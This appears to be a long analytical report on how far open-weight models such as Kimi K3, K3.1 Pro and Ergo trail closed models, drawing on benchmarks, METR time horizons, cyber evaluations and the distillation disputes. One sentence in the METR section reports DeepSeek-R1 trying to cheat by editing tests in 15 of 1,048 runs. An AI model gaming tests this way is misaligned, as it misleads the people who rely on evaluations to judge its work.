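1. **Models of similar size.** scaling01 reports a remark by Michael Truell, head of the coding company Cursor, that Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models are about as large as Cursor's own model of 1.5 trillion parameters, and takes this to mean Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, a little less than double V4 Pro, so V4 Pro is also close to 1.5 trillion. Similar size would predict similar recall, and V4 Pro does at least as well as GPT-5.4. This fits the explanation, on second-hand figures.
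2. **The same model at different effort.** V4 Pro scored almost 12 points higher at its Max setting than at High. The weights, and so the stored facts, were identical. Longer reasoning may help a model find a fact it has stored, or eliminate wrong candidates, or simply make it readier to answer. In any case the gain came from something other than size or training data.
3. **The same base model with new training on top.** Z.ai said that GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and owes every gain to later training, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes it. If facts live in the base model, GLM-5.3 should have improved at code and security and hardly at all on SimpleQA. That would be the best of the three tests for anyone who ran both models with Epoch AI's new prompt.

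Model size probably matters, since R1 was much smaller than V4 Pro and recalled much less. But size doesn't explain why Google's model leads the others by so much. Google's advantage may come from its training data, but outsiders don't know how large Gemini 3.1 Pro is or what Google trained it on.

Contamination is a further nuisance here, because a published list of 1,000 facts is easy to memorise. Epoch AI suspects it in Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

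Humanity's Last Exam tests both knowledge and reasoning, and open models trail on it more consistently. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports, from Z.ai's own table, that GLM-5.2 scored about ten points below Opus 4.8 and five below Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it got 99.2% on AIME 2026. V4 Pro had trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost seven points. *How far behind are open models?* describes the open models' scores on this exam as partly self-reported, so the real gaps may be wider.

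One exception is the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot announced in November 2025 had set a new record on Humanity's Last Exam (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). The model used tools as it reasoned. If those tools included web search, the record shows that an open model can look up what it doesn't remember, which matters more to most users than recall does.

### Long autonomous tasks

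METR calculates time horizons, the lengths of task that a model can complete with a 50% and an 80% chance of success. The figures below are in minutes and come from data METR published in June 2025 with its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 29 | 4.6 |
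| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 | 6.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (open)** | 20 January 2025 | 27 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 54 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 92 | 20.4 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, May update (open)** | 28 May 2025 | 31 | 3.8 |

The first closed model to match the original R1 was October's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 90 days before it. The first to match the May update was o1, released 174 days before it, which agrees with METR's summary that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were level with the frontier of late 2024. At 80% reliability, the May update scored slightly lower than the original, and o1-preview had passed that score 258 days before. The ranges are wide (1 to 11 minutes for that score), so the 258-day gap is only weak evidence that an open model may fall further behind when the user needs it to succeed nearly every time.

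METR's set-up may have lowered the open models' scores. Its staff spent about one working day per model trying to get the best performance from it, less than for some earlier models, and accessed the models through an outside service. They also scored a run zero if the model tried to cheat, for example by editing the tests, and confirmed 15 such attempts in 1,048 runs of the May R1.

Later data are sparse. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* cites a time horizon of 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, and calls it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 255 days earlier. A strict rule would compare it with o3 or the smaller o4-mini, the first closed models in the table's data set above 58 minutes, for a lag of 204 days. K2 Thinking is also the last open model in the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR moved to a larger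 set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, leaving out, among others, some that had been far from the frontier when they were released. According to the forum post *louismegatron's Shortform*, the new set includes no Chinese models.

That makes the most recent METR-based estimate look firmer than it is. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in 2026 and put open models about 4.4 months behind, with closed models able to handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The two numbers are one measurement, linked by the 5.5 months in which, on Mozilla's fit, closed models double their time horizon:

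lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, and at that rate the same ratio of 1.74 would mean a lag of only 3.2 months. Mozilla puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so an open model with 1/1.74 of that horizon would manage about seven hours. Because so few open models have been measured, the 4.4-month estimate is mainly an extrapolation from earlier trends.

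The forum post proposes making up for the lag by running the cheaper open model several times. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so two attempts at 50% give 75%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but METR has evidence that they aren't. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed third succeeds half the time, one attempt solves 50% of all the tasks and two attempts solve only 58%. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can tell which one worked.

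Long jobs also require a model to keep track of long inputs, and here the gap was wide. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and V4 Pro 41% on a test of finding several planted facts in a text of a million tokens (roughly, word fragments).

METR's tasks have begun to saturate, and since May 2026 METR has warned that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people much longer, along with open-ended ones that need judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, so closed models did not yet have much of a lead over open ones on that kind of work.

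### Furniture assembly

Epoch AI tests spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly. According to its *Open-weight models*, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months in September 2026, compared with four months on Epoch AI's general index earlier in the year. At the average pace of 5.2 points a month, a seven-month lag would correspond to about 36 points.

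The test is small, with sixty photographs of three objects, and one unlucky build could shift the result by weeks. But few developers are likely to have trained their models for questions about half-built furniture. The seven-month lag is close to the eight to ten months by which open models generally trail on private benchmarks, so the novelty of the task may explain it as well as any particular difficulty with spatial reasoning or images.

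### Cybersecurity

Four organisations have estimated the cybersecurity lag, and their answers lie closer together than those for programming.

| Estimate | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cybersecurity fit | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
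| AISI, long exercises | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, time horizons | Open models in general | – | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 months |

The UK's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a wider gap of 6 to 10 months. In the study, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks across four levels of difficulty, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level. CAISI, using different tests, also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure the best supported in the table.

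On AISI's longer exercises in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 dropped back to the level of Opus 4.5, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier in this field. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises, and it can't tell whether the models lacked security skill or the ability to sustain a long task. The METR data make the second explanation plausible. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

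The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured time horizons on 291 security tasks. Lyptus estimated that the leading models' horizon had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a 5.7-month lag means that open models could handle tasks about half as long as the leading models could. However, the measured horizon depends on the token budget. GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised the model's budget from two million tokens to ten million.

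In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks using an adapted version of the method behind its general index. In October 2026 it ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model on this combined measure, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. The starting point of that count is uncertain by some weeks. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights while it finished safety work.

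All of these figures describe past progress, a limitation that matters more in cybersecurity than in most fields. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had seen since it began testing, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps, so it can have a four-month lag and still score 21.4% on ExploitBench against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI says its result does not predict whether or when open models will repeat the April jumps.

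## Kimi K3 and the claim that China had erased the lead

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own app and API and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within days the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*, which relied mainly on a ranking by user votes. On broader measures K3 was level with closed models three to five months older, and Moonshot had written that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

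### Launch week

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, 13 more than Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6. Most of the other figures below come from Artificial Analysis's round-up of that week, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), for which it ran the leading models at their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Released | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
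| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 59 | $1.04 |
| **Kimi K3** | 16 July | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 56 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 55 | $0.99 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 16 June | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 24 April | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 came third, six points above the best open model, at about a third of Fable 5's cost.

Axios relied on Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena, where K3 had beaten Fable 5 and Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and passed Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. Axios contrasted this with CAISI's finding in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. The outlet had been more careful in its launch-day story, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), which warned that K3 had been available for only hours.

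Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made as strong a claim as Axios in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce titled its summary of the debate *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

Stocks also fell. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, compared the falls to those of January 2025, but they were much smaller. Google lost 4.4% on the day and Nvidia a little over 2%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Kimi K3*.

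### What a lead in user votes means

Arena turns its users' choices between pairs of anonymous answers into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes. On the usual chess-style scale, a model rated R_A beats a model rated R_B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* gives the front-end coding ratings on launch day as 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol. K3's 48-point lead means voters should prefer it to Fable 5 about 57 times in 100.

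Early ratings are also noisy. If K3's rating rested on 200 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance could move it by about 48 points either way, as much as its entire lead over Fable 5. With 2,000 votes, the margin would shrink to about 15 points. Launch-day reports highlight whichever leaderboard a new model tops, so they tend to favor lucky results.

K3's front-end lead was probably not luck, since it still held first place a week later. In the text ranking, K3 tied Sol and entered the top ten on launch day. By the last full week of July it had fallen to 11th and Claude models held the top six places, according to 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026), though the website is not a strong source.

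A more serious problem is that voters judge models only on the small jobs they bring to the site. Epoch AI describes the skill behind a high coding rating as whatever it takes to make an appealing application that works as the user intended, which users can judge in a minute or two. Once every leading model can build a working web page, votes depend on taste. A new model with a fresh visual style may gain from its novelty, though that is a guess. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that people were drawing quick conclusions from nearly saturated tests and ratings instead of giving K3 very hard problems. He thought the frontier had moved so far that a good model some months behind it "looks like the future to many".

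Arena's front-end board is therefore good evidence that K3 was the model to try for web design in July 2026, but it is a poor measure of any national lead in AI.

### Moonshot's own benchmarks

Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 covered images or agent work. Moonshot published no results on very long inputs, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or hard mathematics. K3 was weak on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark.

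According to the post's footnotes, Fable 5's safety filters send some requests to a weaker model. This happened on 35% of the tasks in one long programming test, and Moonshot acknowledged that it may have lowered Fable 5's score. On one of Moonshot's in-house tests, 10% of the tasks set off Sol's cybersecurity filter. The scores are fair for customers choosing between products, because customers get the filters too, but they favor K3 in a comparison of what Chinese and American developers can build.

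Moonshot also ran K3 at its "max" reasoning effort on every test. Mowshowitz objected that this typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol on similar tests. Effort can change a score a great deal, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a chart comparing K3 at max effort with rivals at ordinary effort would be misleading.

That objection has less force against the Artificial Analysis index, where Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8 also ran at "max". K3 cost slightly less per task than Sol and scored two points lower, so its score did not depend on unusually high spending. A maximum-effort comparison does not show how a model performs when the user wants a quick or cheap answer, and K3 launched with no lower setting. For a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the cost per task at low effort as $1.15 for K3 and $0.26 for Sol. K3 also produced text at little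 more than half Sol's speed. On a private test of office work, K3 came second only to Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

Maximum effort is the right setting for measuring a lag, so long as every model gets it, because the aim is to find the first date on which anyone could reach a given level. Results at that setting are weak evidence of whether K3 was a good substitute for a closed model in daily use. In its post, Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and Sol.

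### Slower evidence

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026), a joint report by the two government testers, found K3 well below the leading American models at hacking and somewhat above GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got about halfway on average, while the best American models nearly finished.

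The assessment covers one field and gives no lag in months. Its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the testers switched off the American models' filters. Still, the gap on ExploitBench is 44 points, far more than the eight points between K3 and GLM-5.2, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that K3 had caught up in every area.

Epoch AI had not yet scored K3 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score from the first results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had published. The score was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, which put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

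Before those results arrived, scaling01 predicted K3's score on Epoch AI's index from its 57 points on the Artificial Analysis index, using the relationship between the two indices for earlier models. The prediction of 158.3 was almost three points too high, though within its margin of error. K3 was a little weaker on Epoch AI's mix of tests than its launch score implied. According to scaling01, agent work and short programming tasks, which were K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3's preliminary score also fits Mozilla's 1 September figure of a five-point gap between the best closed and open models on Epoch AI's index, where Fable 5 has 160.

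People who had used K3 mostly arrived at similar answers.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | At least four months behind, most likely six |
| Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* | Roughly three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine |
| Dean Ball of OpenAI | Level with the best public models of early 2026 at agent programming |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | About eight months behind in pretraining |
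| "roon", an OpenAI employee | At least level with the best public models |

Greenblatt's figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and he inferred it from how well K3 solves mathematics without writing out its working. Mowshowitz agreed that K3 was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training. These are informed opinions, some from people with an interest in the answer. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that K3 had shortened the gap but was brittle in a way that suggested tuning to benchmarks. Even roon, the most enthusiastic of them, expected people to find K3 less useful in practice than its launch numbers suggested.

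Mowshowitz counted ten earlier releases since R1 that had raised the same talk of China catching up. He observed that China looks a day further behind with each day that passes without a Chinese release, and that each release then seems to close the gap. This is the running lag, and the headlines appear only when it drops.

### 16 July or 27 July

Moonshot kept its promise to release K3's weights. Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that they came out on 27 July, and Willison (2026) confirmed the release the same day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The files take up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone can download them, but the licence requires large companies that sell access to AI models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

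The choice of date adds eleven days to every estimate.

| Measure | Matching closed model | Days to 16 July | Days to 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, July | Fable 5, 9 June | 37 | 48 |
| Raschka's comparison | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 84 | 95 |
| Preliminary Epoch index | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 133 | 144 |

The middle row comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put K3 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. The table includes GPT-5.5 because OpenAI released it 95 days earlier, on 23 April.

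For open-weight models, the count should run to 27 July, when Moonshot released K3's weights. Until then K3 was a closed model, and Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights. Access was also limited, as Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because it had run out of computing capacity. The release let other companies serve the model, and Willison found seven offering it on the first day.

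The claim that China had caught up, by contrast, compares what two countries' developers can do, so 16 July is the better date. Even that is arguably late, since Moonshot had K3 working before it launched, but the American companies also had unreleased models. Either way, the eleven days matter much less than the choice of test, which changes the lag by three months.

### Distillation: the accusations and the replies

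Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can use a rival model's answers as worked examples, or use the rival model to grade the attempts of the model being trained. If Chinese developers did this on a large scale, it would help explain why they catch up quickly. American companies and officials repeatedly accused them of this in 2026.

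| Date | Accuser | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | Chinese competitors distil its models |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| 23 April | White House | Entities based mainly in China distil American models on an "industrial scale" |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, White House technology adviser | Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to develop K3 |

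Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* gives the dates of the first three, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying* gives the totals. Toner (2026) also cited a Google report on the subject in testimony to the US Senate. Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He also accused the company of building an internal platform for distillation and obtaining banned Nvidia chips (Quartz, 2026).

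The accusers objected to covert access that broke the providers' terms, not to distillation itself. Anthropic said that developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios calling such uses vital to open innovation.

The main public reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with a summary, reports that the ministry flatly rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. These claims are in tension, although a company can distil openly available models without using Claude. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the April memorandum as a new round of technology controls. Moonshot did not answer a request for comment from CyberScoop,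 a security news site. DeepSeek had earlier said that text from OpenAI's models entered V3's training data by accident, through web pages.

Some evidence suggests that K3's training data contained Claude's writing. One tester quoted by Mowshowitz found that K3 said it was Claude about one time in ten. The researcher Jan Betley found that K3, like Claude, gave lower odds of an AI bubble bursting when the question involved an investment in Anthropic. Neither result shows how Moonshot got the text or how much it helped.

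### How much distillation could explain

In mid-2026 the policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that good quantitative analysis of this question was missing. The analysis published since then is mostly guesswork, though some of it is careful. In July, Sokhansanj (2026) was still urging policymakers, in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, to ask how much distillation contributes before imposing new restrictions.

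The 16 million exchanges are about twenty times the roughly 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1. Even split among three companies and heavily filtered, they could supply several large fine-tuning sets, but they are far too few to replace the text that a base model learns from. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at Zyphra, an American company that also distils other models, says that such data mostly serves as a "cold start" before reinforcement learning, which produces the real leaps in ability. On this account, distillation saves a developer from paying people to write examples, and a developer without it would pay more and take longer but could still reach the same ability.

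Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before K3, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's outputs only in the last stages of training. This fits the view that K3 was closer to the frontier in its later training than in its base model.

The only attempt to break down K3's unusually large benchmark gains by cause is a guess by the researcher Gavin Leech, quoted by Mowshowitz. Leech attributed 25% of the gains to tuning to benchmarks and 15% to distillation from Claude. Leech credited nearly half of the distillation share to using strong models as judges to throw out bad answers, and only 3 of the 15 points to imitating Claude's text.

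If Leech's guess is right and distillation accounts for 15% of K3's entire improvement over Kimi K2.6, it added about two of the 13 points K3 gained on the Artificial Analysis index. Without them K3 would have scored 55, the same as GPT-5.5, and its lag on 27 July would have been 95 days instead of 48. On the preliminary Epoch index K3 gained about four points, so distillation would account for 0.6 of a point. OpenAI's models have been gaining about 1.2 points a month on that index, so removing the effect of distillation would add roughly two weeks to the lag. The difference is larger on the Artificial Analysis index mainly because the top models' scores there were so close together.

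scaling01 tried a different approach and looked for a date when Chinese progress sped up suspiciously. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. But scaling01 did not think much of this as an estimate. Following is easier than leading, so the same pattern could appear with no distillation at all.

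The Decoder proposed a third kind of evidence. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs should be strong in general and weak in cybersecurity, as K3 was. The argument is not strong, because K3 was still the best open model in cybersecurity and looked weak beside American models that had just made exceptional gains in that field. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cited Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as an open model with good cybersecurity skills, which it is unlikely to have learned from Claude because the filters block such requests.

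Distillation shortens the lag only if it helps followers more than leaders, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The essay also says that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up, and that to overtake the rival it needs better algorithms or data of its own. Closed companies can reduce the benefit by hiding their models' reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's. Measuring the effect of distillation cleanly would require training the same model with and without a rival's outputs, and the developers best placed to do that are the ones accused of distillation.

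## Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo and the lag of Western open models

In early December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and the highest-scoring American one was Amazon's Ergo. Raschka compared both with closed models on 3 December and found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind. The leading American open model therefore trailed the leading Chinese one by about three months.

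### Raschka's comparison

Raschka calculated the release-day lag of each major open model using scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Progress Index on 27 October 2026, when it announced version 5 of its better-known Intelligence Index. Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index are not comparable, because the tests change.

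The closed leader on 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

| Open model | Score | Weights public | First closed model at that level | Lag on release day | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 4 November | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 1 December | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

The running lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December because K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, was still the best open-weight model. Closed models had first reached that score on 1 September. The lag will keep growing until somebody publishes weights that score above 337. Ergo did not reset it because Ergo scored lower. New closed models don't affect it either. Fable 5.2 widened the score gap to 31 points, but the lag is still counted from the release of Fable 5.1.

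The 14-point gap between the two open models produces an 84-day difference in lag, the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If K3.1 Pro had scored 323, its lag on 4 November would have been 148 days instead of 64. Raschka gives no margins of error, so it is unclear how easily chance could have changed K3.1 Pro's lag from one figure to the other.

Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its app and API since about 23 October and promised in Kimi's launch post to release the weights by 4 November. Counting from the launch would shorten the lag to 52 days. The delay in releasing the weights had a larger effect on the score gap. On 27 October, the best closed model scored 58 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind, and the best downloadable models scored 32, 26 points behind.

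### Where the two models are strong

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. Moonshot says it used reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. K3 scored 21% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, according to a chart published by Mistral. Artificial Analysis measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, the highest score of any model it had tested. But on Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, the score rose only from 56% to 61%, so the Terminal-Bench jump probably overstates the general improvement.

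K3.1 Pro was far behind the leading models on newer and harder tests. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, it scored 34% against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis says that 60% of version 5 consists of tests with private questions or answers, and that the gap between open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12 with the new version. This is consistent with the longer lags that open models generally show on private benchmarks.

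The most detailed results for Ergo come from its developer. Amazon (2026) compared it with seven other open models on 12 benchmarks, running most of the tests itself and taking the other results from public leaderboards. The table gives the scores on four of the benchmarks, in percent. AI SWE consists of software tasks from Amazon's businesses, which the company kept out of Ergo's training data.

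| Model | Developer | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 35.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 3.1 |
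| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| *Claude Opus 5.5 (closed)* | Anthropic (US) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 61.2 |
| *GPT-5.5 (closed)* | OpenAI (US) | 55.3 | 69.2 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

Ergo led the open models on all three of Amazon's internal tests, and K3.1 Pro led them on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the internal tests the most objective measure because no model could have trained on the questions. But Ergo's developers know what Amazon's work looks like and may have trained the model for similar tasks. Moonshot could likewise have trained K3.1 Pro for the public tests.

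Independent results favour K3.1 Pro, which is 14 points ahead in Raschka's comparison. The Agent Arena Index ranks Ergo fourth among open models and first among American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). The three open models above it must therefore come from outside the United States.

Amazon's own test still supports Raschka's dating of Ergo. On AI SWE, Ergo beat GPT-5.5, from April, and Claude Opus 4.8, from May, but trailed every current closed model, as one would expect of a model level with Fable 5. It also took less time and cost less per task than K3.1 Pro, at 14.3 minutes and $1.41 compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58.

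### How the lead passed from Meta to Chinese developers

Meta was the leading open developer in 2024. It released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 71 days behind closed models by Raschka's count, which appears to start from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May. Raschka's chart begins in May 2024, so the lag would be longer if an older closed model had already reached Llama's score. WeirdML's results suggest that one had, since Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4 on that benchmark.

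Meta lost the lead in the winter that followed. Llama 4 Maverick, released on 5 April 2025, scored 133.13 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost seven points below DeepSeek-R1, which had come out 75 days earlier. Maverick was about level with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that had been out for 100 days. Unlike the best open models at the time, Maverick did not reason at length before answering.

From R1 until May 2026, every open model that raised the record on Epoch AI's index came from a Chinese company, first DeepSeek, then Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article published soon after K3's launch, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 each led the open models on the Artificial Analysis index before Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook them in June 2026. K3 retook the lead when its weights came out in July.

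Usage also shifted toward open models, though less uniformly. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models. Mozilla reports that eight of the service's ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, seven of them built by Chinese companies. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led OpenRouter by number of requests for 51 weeks. However, OpenRouter's customers are people who compare models and providers, and its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

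An American company could still attract users when it released weights, even with a model that was not the best. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many first-month downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so gpt-oss must have had more than twice as many as R1.

### The Western releases after Llama 4

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. It scored 140.79 on Epoch AI's index, five points below Alibaba's July Qwen3, the open leader at the time. In CAISI's tests, it also trailed the May 2025 update of R1 on six of eight benchmarks, by as much as ten points on GPQA, but beat it on the two cybersecurity benchmarks.

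Google released Gemma 4 31B on 2 April 2026, but it has no score in Epoch AI's table, which runs to May. It has 31 billion parameters, while the leading Chinese models have a trillion or more. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, on 4 June. Nvidia is unusually open, publishing training data and methods as well as weights for parts of the Nemotron family, but Nemotron 3 Ultra ranks last on all 12 benchmarks in Amazon's comparison.

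Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October and released the weights at the end of the month. Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 points, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. After three more weeks of reinforcement learning, Mistral called the finished version the best open-weight model for coding. The evidence for this is thin:

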